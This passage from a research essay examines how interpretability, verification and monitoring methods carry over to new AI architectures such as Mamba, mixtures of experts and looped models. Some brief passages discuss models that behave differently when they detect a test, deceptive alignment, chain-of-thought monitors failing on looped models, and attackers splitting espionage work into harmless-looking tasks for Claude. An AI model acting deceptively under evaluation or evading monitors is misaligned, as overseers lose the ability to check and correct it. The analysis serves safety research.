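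The early work on Mamba shows how much can depend on a few people. Paulo worked on both the guide to Mamba and the first tests of transformer tools on it. Garriga-Alonso supervised the project that produced the guide and co-wrote the circuit paper. Sharma was first author of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* and helped create NNsight. If two or three of them had chosen other topics, the lag for Mamba might have been much longer.

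Any single lag is a noisy measurement. Mamba's four-month lag, for example, may reflect who happened to be interested as much as how easy the architecture was to study.

### The cost of large models

A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory just to load its weights, at two bytes each. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that this is more than the graphics chips in a single server can hold. Kimi K2 would need about two terabytes at the same precision. It uses only 3% of its parameters for each token, but the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be loaded.

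Researchers can reduce the cost by sharing models that are already running. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues run a service called NDIF that keeps large open models loaded for many researchers at once. A researcher submits a short program describing the experiment, and the service returns only the numbers requested. They suggest that companies could use the same software for their own models. In principle, this would let outsiders experiment on a model's internals without receiving the weights.

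The computing power a method needs also affects whether people choose it. Barez and colleagues explain that probes need little but give only a coarse picture, while circuit discovery gives more detail but can be impractical on leading models. Herbst and colleagues labelled whole experts partly because training a sparse autoencoder for every layer needs so much computing power.

Computing requirements explain the delay between a method's first adaptation and a working one better than they explain the wait for the first adaptation, which can use a tiny model. The first transformer verifier took only about 25 seconds on small test models, yet it came 32 months after the transformer.

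### Comparing the cases

Interpretability tools reached Mamba in four months, while verification took 32 months to reach transformers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if researchers mainly waited for an architecture to become dominant, because transformers already dominated language processing by 2019 and Mamba was still not dominant by April 2024. Access and cost don't explain the delay in verification either, since Shi and colleagues used small models they could train themselves.

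There was little to adapt for part of those 32 months, because fast verifiers such as CROWN didn't appear until 2018. Measured from then, the delay was between 14 and 25 months, which is still much longer than four months. The remaining difference could come from harder mathematics or a shortage of verification researchers, and this comparison can't separate the two.

Comparing two methods on Mamba is more informative because the architecture and weights are the same. Relevance propagation reached Mamba in six months and verification in 35, although both needed new rules. Much of the mathematics for a simple verifier already existed. In Danielle and Paulo's equations, Mamba's recurrent update consists mainly of products, exponentials and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Shi and colleagues had published linear bounds for products and exponentials in 2020, and similar bounds work for softplus.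 A valid but imprecise verifier for Mamba was probably possible in early 2024, so missing mathematics probably doesn't explain the whole 35 months.

Mathematical difficulty may still have discouraged people from trying. When Xie and Alanwar carried ranges through ordinarily trained models of this type, the results were at least 500 times too wide. A researcher who expected this might reasonably have chosen another project, and an outside observer could not distinguish that from a shortage of researchers.

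The MoE evidence is harder to interpret because Mixtral's release changed several things at once. It gave outsiders a strong model to study and showed that the design could compete with the best open transformers, and TransformerLens supported the model within five months. The increase in MoE research from 2024 therefore fits the explanations based on access, waiting and software about equally well.

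Mamba helps to separate the effect of access to weights from that of researchers waiting for an architecture to become dominant. Its weights were open, and the first interpretability work came within months even though it wasn't dominant. Open weights can therefore be enough for a first adaptation, at least when somebody is interested. The opposite case would be a dominant architecture with no open weights. Recurrent depth could become one, but the reports about GPT-6 Astra date only from September 2026, and small looped models are already open.

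Open weights did not bring quick results for every method on MoE models. Bayesian methods for MoE language models appeared about 20 months after Mixtral's release, and detailed studies of single experts took more than two years. Memory may be one reason for the delay, and could explain why Mamba got attention first despite being less popular. Mixtral's 47 billion parameters take up 94 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than most single graphics chips of the time could hold. The largest of the original Mamba models needs less than six gigabytes. Smaller MoE models later reduced this obstacle.

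Fifteen pairs of architectures and methods, some of them unfinished, are too few to estimate how many months each cause adds. A yearly count of verification researchers would help separate the effect of a shortage of people from that of difficult mathematics. TransformerLens may soon provide a better test of the software explanation, because Larson is developing a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft the adapter for each new architecture. If the library then supports new designs within days but research on them remains sparse, we can be more confident that software was not the main cause.

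## Methods that do not depend on the architecture

Methods that do not depend on the architecture avoid an adaptation lag. Some use only a network's inputs and outputs, so they can run on a new architecture the day it appears. Others also need a list of the network's operations or a vector from inside it. The methods that require the fewest assumptions about a network usually provide the least information about how it works, and some need far more computation.

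### Inputs and outputs only

Conformal prediction replaces a network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one a chosen share of the time. Suppose a classifier names the animal in a photograph, and its sets should contain the right animal 90% of the time. A program scores 99 photographs that the network did not see in training. Each score is one minus the probability that the network assigned to the right animal. The program uses the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new photograph, the set contains every animal whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every animal with a probability of at least 0.15.

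If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it takes one of the first 90 is 90%. For $n$ photographs and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$th smallest score, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The argument does not depend on the network, so it holds for a CNN, a transformer or a random number generator. A bad network produces larger sets. The guarantee holds only on average. If the sets contain the right animal in 95% of photographs of common species and 45% of photographs of rare ones, and one photograph in ten shows a rare species, the sets still contain the right animal 90% of the time overall. The guarantee no longer holds if later photographs come from a different source.

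Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularized in 2017, corrects a classifier that is too confident on average. It divides the network's scores by a constant $T$ before softmax turns them into probabilities. With two classes and scores of 3 and 1, the top class gets a probability of 0.88. With $T=2$, it gets 0.73. A program chooses $T$ using examples with known answers, which takes very little computation. Scaling doesn't change the top class, so accuracy stays the same. But with two classes, it doesn't change the ranking of inputs by certainty either, so it can't help identify which answers are wrong.

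Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2016, work on any architecture that people can train. The same network is trained several times from different random starting weights, and the disagreement between the copies is used as a measure of uncertainty. Five copies take five times the computation to train and run, which is too much for most large models and explains why Berry and colleagues retrained only one layer of their diffusion model. The copies can also all make the same mistake because they share training data.

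LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) explain a single output by changing the input. LIME removes random words from a text, or patches from a picture, and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting changes in the output. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities that a review is positive:

| Words present | Probability |
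|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.3 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not" and "good" | 0.1 |

Adding "not" changes the result by −0.2 if "good" is absent and by −0.8 if it is present, so its share is the average, −0.5. The share for "good" is the average of 0.4 and −0.2, which is 0.1. The shares add up to −0.4, the full change from 0.5 to 0.1. With 20 words there are about a million combinations, so in practice programs test only a sample. Many of the combinations are broken sentences unlike anything in the training data. Two networks with the same outputs get the same explanation, even if they compute those outputs differently.

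Behavioural tests have the same limit. If a model refuses 1,000 harmful requests out of 1,000, a developer can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about 0.3% of similar ones. The figure doesn't apply to other kinds of request, or to a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. For this reason, Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

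### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a guarantee of robustness from inputs and outputs alone. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs a classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Lecuyer and colleagues showed in 2018 that small changes to the picture can't alter the result of this vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest guarantee that the votes alone can support. The answer stays the same for any change smaller than

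$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)=-1.28$, so $R=0.25\times 2.56=0.64$. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.64 could move one pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each.

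The proof shows that the worst classifier that could have produced these votes has a flat boundary between the two answers. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the picture, or 0.64. An attacker has to move the picture that far before half of the copies fall on the other side. Any other classifier with the same votes is at least as safe, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the architecture. Cohen and colleagues note that other certification methods at the time either assumed a particular architecture or needed extensive customization for a new one.

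The guarantee covers only the vote. The original classifier can get most of the noisy copies right and still get the picture itself wrong, so a developer who certifies the vote but then runs the original classifier once to save time has no guarantee. Noise also makes the pictures harder to recognize. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was right 67% of the time with $\sigma=0.25$ but only 44% with $\sigma=1$.

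Programs cannot practically calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so they estimate it from samples and accept a small chance of error. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture and 100,000 of each small CIFAR-10 picture. Its system processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies a second, so one certificate took about two minutes. Extra samples bring little benefit once nearly all the votes agree. If every copy gets the same answer, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the allowed chance of error is 0.1%, the largest possible radius is 1.60 with 10,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000.

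Plain smoothing also needs a classifier trained on noisy pictures, which, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out, makes it impractical to use an existing one. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) got around this by training a separate network to clean up each noisy copy before the classifier sees it. Carlini and colleagues found that an ordinary diffusion model could do the cleaning, since its training consists of removing this kind of noise. They only had to find the denoising step with the right amount of noise, using

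$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the diffusion process adds noise. For $\sigma=0.5$, the right step is the one where $\alpha_t=0.8$. The program multiplies the noisy picture by $\sqrt{0.8}$ and runs the diffusion model once. Running it repeatedly, as an image generator does, took much longer and made the classifier less accurate, probably because each extra step adds new noise and destroys some information about the original picture.

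The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures that each method classified correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius:

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best other method before 2022 or in that year | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57% | 71% |
| 1 | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| 2 | 19% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% | 13% |

Diffusion models helped a great deal against small changes but not at all against large ones. Part of the gain probably came from the classifier's extra training data, which the rival methods did not have. Still, a new architecture improved an existing safety method two years after the first high-quality diffusion models, and nobody had to retrain either network.

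### Software that handles any computation graph

A verifier based on linear relaxation proves properties of the original network without voting or sampling, but it needs a rule for each operation. Xu, Shi and colleagues published a library called auto_LiRPA in February 2020 that automates the rest. It treats a network as a computation graph, a diagram showing which operation feeds which, then looks up linear bounds for each operation and combines them through the graph. Shi also led the work on the first transformer verifier, which came out the same month. The researchers had derived that verifier's bounds by hand for that one architecture.

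With such a library, a new arrangement of familiar operations needs no new mathematics. A residual connection, for instance, is just an addition. For a new operation, somebody still has to derive bounds and check that they are valid. Some operations, such as a router that switches between experts, have no good bounds because their output can jump, and no pair of straight lines can stay close to both sides of a jump.

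General rules also give looser bounds, because they ignore how numbers depend on each other. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, a rule for products gives −1 as the lower bound for $x$ times itself, although a square can't be negative. A programmer can add a special rule for squares, but then has to do the same for every other common combination, such as softmax. The library makes a first adaptation much quicker, but a tight verifier may still take months of work on the particular architecture.

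Its best-known successor, α,β-CROWN, automatically adjusts the slopes of the bounds and splits ReLUs into separate cases when the bounds are too loose to show whether a property holds. It won the field's annual competition in 2021 and in several later years. Both programs can prove more about a small network than smoothing can, but they cannot handle some of the much larger networks on which smoothing runs.

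### Vectors to read and change

Probes and steering only need a vector inside the network that carries useful information, regardless of how the network computed it. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to a series of papers from about 2015 to 2018, which tested whether a simple classifier could recover grammatical categories or sentence length from a layer's internal numbers. Many of these papers studied recurrent networks. Researchers then applied probes to transformers, and later to Mamba and RWKV, where Paulo and colleagues needed no new equations.

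A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. *Convergence Without Understanding* tested this on language models with 800 reasoning problems. The researchers trained a probe to predict from one model's internal vectors whether that model would answer correctly. When they used the probe on other models, its predictions were right 66% of the time, only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on the test.

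Choosing the vector can also require knowledge of the architecture. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) first represented each word by averaging its vectors over all token positions. In models that generate text from left to right, this gave almost any two words a similarity close to 1. The vector at the first position in these models contains some very large numbers that hardly depend on the text, and they dominated the average. The method ran without errors, but its results were meaningless until Cárdenas Piepereit left out the first position.

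### Whether different architectures learn the same features

If different architectures represented information in the same way, a tool fitted to one network might work on the next after a simple conversion. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared model of reality, regardless of their architecture or whether they learn from pictures or text. They compared 78 vision models and found that the stronger models had more similar representations.

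Huh and colleagues compare networks using nearest neighbours. For each picture, a program lists the ten pictures with the closest vectors in each network. If the two lists share three pictures, that picture scores 0.3. The same measure can compare a vision model with a language model, using pictures for one and their captions for the other. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models.

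The most direct evidence about architecture comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on every layer of Mamba and of Pythia, a transformer of similar size. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity on a million tokens was most strongly correlated with it. They also made two comparisons without Mamba, to see how much of any difference came from chance in training:

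| What Wang and colleagues compared with Pythia | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the correlation by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture did. Mamba may have had a small advantage because it has twice as many layers, and so twice as many features to choose from. Individual neurons hardly matched, so the similarity appears only after a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has separated the features. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark. Features for more complex ideas, which probably matter more for safety, usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Both models also learned from the same text, split into the same tokens, which may explain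 much of the similarity.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* later found that nearly all of Mamba's features (99.98%) have a counterpart in Pythia, but this is weak evidence because the researchers did not measure how much overlap chance alone would produce. They also counted features as counterparts if their overlap was only above 0.35, a cut-off they chose after seeing that all the overlaps lay between 0.23 and 0.41. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, an overlap of 0.35 means that they share about 52 of them.

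The wider claim of convergence faces similar measurement problems. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score, compares all the similarities between samples at once. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports an average CKA of 0.61 for pairs of trained language models and 0.86 for pairs of untrained models with random weights. Cárdenas Piepereit found a larger gap in the middle layers of one pair, where CKA was 0.01 for the trained models and 0.8 for untrained ones. A score that is higher for untrained networks can't be good evidence of what networks learn. The nearest-neighbour score did better in Cárdenas Piepereit's test, at 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained pair and about 0.05 for the untrained one.

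Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why such scores can be too high. Larger vectors raise CKA even between unrelated networks, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculating the best score many times. If $s$ is the real score and $\tau$ is a level that few shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

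$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. A score of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.07 if $\tau$ is 0.25. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the ability of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which samples are close together, but not on the distances between them.

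In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned even the agreement on neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 captioned pictures. In a set that small, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so two networks can agree without having much in common. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million samples, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same make of car. The agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

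This last result is fairly encouraging for safety tools, which usually have to move from one language model to another rather than from pictures to text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", a claim that is much easier to defend for networks trained on the same kind of data. But few of these comparisons isolate the architecture, because the paired models often differ in size and training data too.

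You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argued that agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They linked all the samples in each network with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects everything with the shortest total length, and counted the links that two networks had in common. The overlap generally grew as models became more capable. It fell, and the trend flattened, when they also required the lengths of the links to agree. They weighted each shared link by

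$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\ln d_1-\ln d_2|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks, and $\tau$ now sets how strict the comparison is. Lengths of 1 and 1.1 give a weight of 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1, but less than 0.0001 when $\tau$ is 0.01.

The tree always includes the link from each sample to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of all the links, so some of the agreement that You and colleagues call global is agreement between close neighbours. Their finding about distances is consistent with that of Gröger and colleagues, and it matters more for safety tools. A steering vector has a direction and a length, so a list of neighbours isn't enough to convert it from one network to another.

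Researchers can learn from data how to convert a steering vector from one model to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder, a kind of SAE with one set of features for two models, on Llama and Qwen. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had used a similar idea to find concepts shared by several models. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the shared features whose directions in Llama were closest to the steering vector's, then took a weighted average of those features' directions in Qwen. After conversion, a vector that made Llama sycophantic also made Qwen sycophantic.

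However, the Qwen and Llama models are both ordinary transformers with about 8 billion parameters, so this is an easy test of independence from architecture. Training the crosscoder also took 100 million pairs of matching vectors, while a new steering vector needs only a set of contrasting examples. The crosscoder is more useful for finding differences. Some of its features belonged to only one model, including one in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. A safety tool that relied only on shared features would miss these.

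Cárdenas Piepereit tried a more direct conversion, training a small network to turn one model's vector for a question into another's. Between three models that generate text from left to right, the network's output identified the right question out of 20 in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. For FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, it did no better than chance. Inserting the converted vectors into a model while it generated text had a detectable effect in only one of three pairs of models, and there the text matched the right question in 7 of 30 trials. These experiments are small, but they suggest that a good match between vectors doesn't ensure that the second model can use them.

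### When a method runs but answers the wrong question

A method that runs on any architecture may still depend on the task that older architectures performed. Randomised smoothing, for example, assumes a classifier with a fixed list of answers. If someone applies it to a language model by adding noise to the vectors that represent a prompt and generating 10,000 replies, the replies will probably all be different, so no answer wins the vote and the radius is zero.

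A developer could fix this by having a second model label every reply as safe or unsafe. If 90% of the replies are safe and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the formula again gives a radius of 0.64. But this only guarantees that "safe" stays the majority label within that radius. One reply in ten is still unsafe, and a user who asks once may get one of those. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a guarantee about individual replies.

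Conformal prediction has a similar problem, because nobody can list every possible paragraph and check which ones belong in the set. A program can instead generate several replies and keep those that score above a threshold, but this fails when none of them is correct. If a model answers a kind of question correctly 5% of the time, ten replies include a correct one only about 40% of the time, so no threshold can bring the coverage to 90%. Somebody also has to decide which replies count as correct, and if another model does this, the guarantee depends on how accurately it does so.

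Temperature scaling can make a language model's probabilities for the next token more accurate, but those aren't probabilities that a statement is true.

Chain-of-thought monitoring can fail in a similar way. A monitor built for earlier models still produces a verdict when it reads a looped model's chain of thought, but that text may contain a smaller share of the model's reasoning.

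## Whether to plan research and model design around the next architecture

Most safety research now uses language models built on transformers. If another design replaces them, only some of this work will carry over. Researchers have to choose what to work on before they know what that design is. Developers have more direct influence because they choose the architecture and when to release it.

### Continuing with today's models

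Tests of behaviour are the easiest to reuse because they need only a system that follows instructions and gives answers. Examples are tests of whether a system helps people make weapons, or behaves better when there are signs that it is being watched. The software that runs and scores such tests would need few changes.

Researchers can also repeat experiments on a new architecture. In some studies, one team trains a model to pursue a hidden goal and other teams try to discover it. In others, researchers let a model cheat during training and then check whether it misbehaves in unrelated situations. Both kinds of study can be run on any trainable model, not just a transformer. The results might differ, but researchers would already know what to ask and how to set up the experiment.

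The argument for interpretability is more speculative. A system with broad knowledge needs little of it for any one task, so most of its features should be inactive at any moment, whatever its architecture. Methods that look for a few active parts, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), should therefore keep working. So far they have worked on Mamba, image generators and diffusion language models. But most of those networks have a residual stream. The usual recipe also worked badly on the image generator FLUX.1 until researchers rescaled the model's vectors.

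Finally, today's models could help people study their successors by running experiments, monitoring the new system or translating its internal vectors into English.

*Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that it will. Monitoring written reasoning won't work on a system that doesn't reason in language, and current interpretability tools might not apply to other architectures. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests that the first problem may already have begun.

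A test reused on a new architecture can also mislead. Suppose a questionnaire reliably identifies language models that flatter their users. A system with a different architecture might pass it and still flatter people. The test would run without errors, so researchers would have to check again that it predicts real behaviour.

Using well-behaved language models as helpers doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* cites a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers split their work into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to Claude. A new system that delegates tasks to a language model could misuse it in the same way.

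Continuing to work on language models takes researchers almost no extra effort now. If a new architecture replaces today's language models, later researchers will have to start again, and until new methods are ready, the public will be exposed to systems that nobody can check properly.

### Looking for principles that last

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in early 2022 that researchers should look for principles likely to survive the next change of paradigm. One of Wentworth's examples is Noether's theorem of 1918, under which every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. For instance, energy is conserved because the laws don't change over time. Noether's proof covered only classical physics, but the principle also holds in quantum mechanics and helped physicists develop that theory.

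Wentworth uses Chris Olah's team as a cautionary example. The team studied circuits in CNNs and then, in Wentworth's view, had to start almost from nothing on transformers. Others think the team's quick progress on transformers owed a lot to its earlier work. The history is consistent with both views, since the transformer work came only 21 months after the CNN work but needed new mathematics for attention.

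A principle can also be too general to use. Wentworth has proved that information passed along a long enough chain is either lost completely or preserved almost perfectly. Something similar may hold in any architecture, but researchers can't use it to work out where Mamba stores a name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had to find that out by experimenting on Mamba itself.

The ideas that have carried over in practice are more modest. The idea behind the tuned lens, for example, carried over from image CNNs to transformers and Mamba because all these networks have a residual stream. Engineers kept the residual stream because it makes deep networks easier to train, and they could drop it if they found something better.

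Wentworth also suggests, as a minimum standard, looking for tools that work on both image and text models, and on both CNNs and transformers. This seems more practical than searching for deep laws. Testing tools this way adds some work to each project for researchers and their funders, but it would reveal many hidden assumptions before a new architecture does.

### Estimating when the next paradigm will come

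Wentworth expected the next paradigm within five years. Nearly five years later, the leading language models still appear to be variants of the transformer.

Scott Alexander makes a similar estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the time something has left is probably about equal to its age. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule suggests nine more years before an equally important advance, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the rule suggests sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within five.

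These numbers follow from a simple assumption. Suppose a paradigm has lasted $a$ years, and today is equally likely to be any point in its lifetime. The chance that it ends within the next $s$ years is

$$P=\frac{s}{a+s}$$

With $a=9$, the chance is $3/12=25\%$ after three years and $9/18=50\%$ after nine.

Alexander also lists the landmark advances that led to language models, with nothing between an early layered network in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. We can test the rule on this gap. In 1976, it would have given even odds of a new paradigm by 1985, which was 25 years too early. In 2000, its middle estimate would have been 2033, which was 23 years too late. In a gap of any length, the middle estimate is too early during the first half and too late during the second. The rule is therefore right on average however long the gap lasts, and it uses no information about AI except the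 date of the last advance.

Even that date depends on what counts as a paradigm. The same list includes chatbots in 2022 and written reasoning in 2024. If we count from 2024, the rule gives a 25% chance of another advance of that size within eight months.

Alexander treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. The list doesn't clearly support this. Seven years passed between deep learning and the transformer, and nine have passed since the transformer, even though the field is now far larger.

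Smaller changes can also break a safety method. Mixtures of experts and recurrent depth both required new research, and neither is on the list. Anyone planning safety research should therefore expect disruptions more often than the rule suggests.

The essay's remarks about speed are more useful for planning. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because developers had to build ever larger models. They now have the computing power, so they could scale up a new design quickly. Alexander also expects companies to stay with language models as long as these improve with scale, and then to try existing proposals.

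Earlier architectures fit that expectation. CNNs, diffusion models, mixtures of experts and looped transformers all existed for years before leading models used them. The next architecture may already be in a published paper, so researchers could study small versions of several candidates now. Most of that work would probably be wasted, but each failed candidate would take only a few researchers' time. The early work on Mamba seems to have been worthwhile, because Mamba layers later appeared in larger hybrids. The work on looped models has been less useful, since there is still no working method for interpreting them.

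### Networks designed to be readable

Developers could instead choose an architecture that suits the methods. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a person can follow them.

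The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each one, they removed as much of the network as they could without making it fail the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

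A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would cause the model to make mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, so studying an interpretable model can reveal weaknesses in ordinary ones.

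*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that people can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable ordinary models, partly because graphics chips are bad at skipping scattered zeros, another example of Hooker's hardware lottery. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the leading ones.

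Researchers have suggested using sparse models to study ordinary models instead of replacing them. In early tests, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that convert the internal vectors of one into those of the other. They changed how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark, single or double, and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other type. Both models had only four layers. With this approach, a research team would pay for the extra work and users would keep their ordinary model.

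A much larger readable model makes a different compromise. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs. An extra module between the transformer and the output layer splits the internal vector into a part $k$ for named concepts, a part $u$ for unnamed concepts that the model found for itself, and a remainder $r$. The score $s_y$ for a possible token $y$ is then an exact sum:

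$$s_y=w_y\cdot k+w_y\cdot u+w_y\cdot r$$

where $w_y$ holds the output layer's weights for that token. To train the module, they built software that labelled more than a trillion tokens with over 33,000 concepts.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that older designs of this kind, which used only named concepts, often lose accuracy because those concepts leave out information that the task needs. The unnamed concepts in Steerling-8B can carry that information, but they are harder to interpret, and the model's headline measure counts them too. The measure is the share of a score that comes from named and unnamed concepts together, so it can make the model look easier to interpret than it is. If named concepts contribute 3 points, unnamed concepts 5 and the remainder 2, the measure is 80%, although named concepts contribute only 30%. The module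 also doesn't show how the transformer beneath it arrived at the concepts.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect on performance. Madsen and colleagues ran a better test by training smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computation. They found that the module changed the exponents of the scaling laws by a small, fixed amount, and concluded that the performance penalty for interpretability doesn't grow with scale.

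A fixed change in an exponent can still make the relative increase in error grow with computation. Suppose the error falls in proportion to $C^{-0.050}$ without the module and $C^{-0.048}$ with it, where $C$ is the amount of computation. The ratio between the two errors would then grow by only 1.4% with every thousandfold increase in $C$.

| Design | Largest size reached | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
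| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for the same ability |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Scores within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times the computation |

Barez and colleagues describe other approaches. Some researchers fine-tune a language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens, which hardly reduces performance. An earlier design changed the activation function to discourage neurons from responding to several concepts at once. It partly failed because the network kept the extra concepts as very weak signals, which a later rescaling step amplified. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, sometimes yield a readable formula, but nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the size of large language models.

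Readability can also be a side effect of saving computation. Herbst and colleagues, for example, found that neurons in mixture-of-experts layers were cleaner than those in ordinary layers. Companies are more likely to adopt a readable design if it also saves them money. Otherwise, the developer pays for the extra computation or labelled data, and users may get a weaker model.

Readable designs can also take time to adapt, since a new architecture may need a new readable version. Steerling's module has an advantage because it sits on top of the network. Madsen and colleagues used it with both diffusion and ordinary left-to-right generation, although the underlying network was a transformer in both cases.

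### Rejecting or delaying an architecture

A developer could also reject an architecture that is too hard to oversee. In their 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues recommend that companies treat monitorability as one factor in decisions about training and release. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model. The group would still accept slightly less readable reasoning in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment, and they warn that firm promises to preserve written reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

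This flexibility is sensible, but it leaves the decision with the company that profits from the release. If Kahn's report is right, OpenAI gave up some capability when it limited the looped design in GPT-6 Astra to keep the reasoning legible. That choice doesn't commit OpenAI to doing the same in its next model, and outsiders can't judge the limit without knowing the architecture.

A stricter policy would delay release until certain tools work on the new design, and the length of the delay would depend on which tools it required. Requiring steering and the tuned lens would have delayed Mamba by four months, and requiring even a basic verifier would have delayed it by 35 months. If a working verifier were required, the leading transformers would still be unreleased after more than nine years. It would therefore make sense to start with measurements that a developer can make in weeks or months,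 such as how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning.

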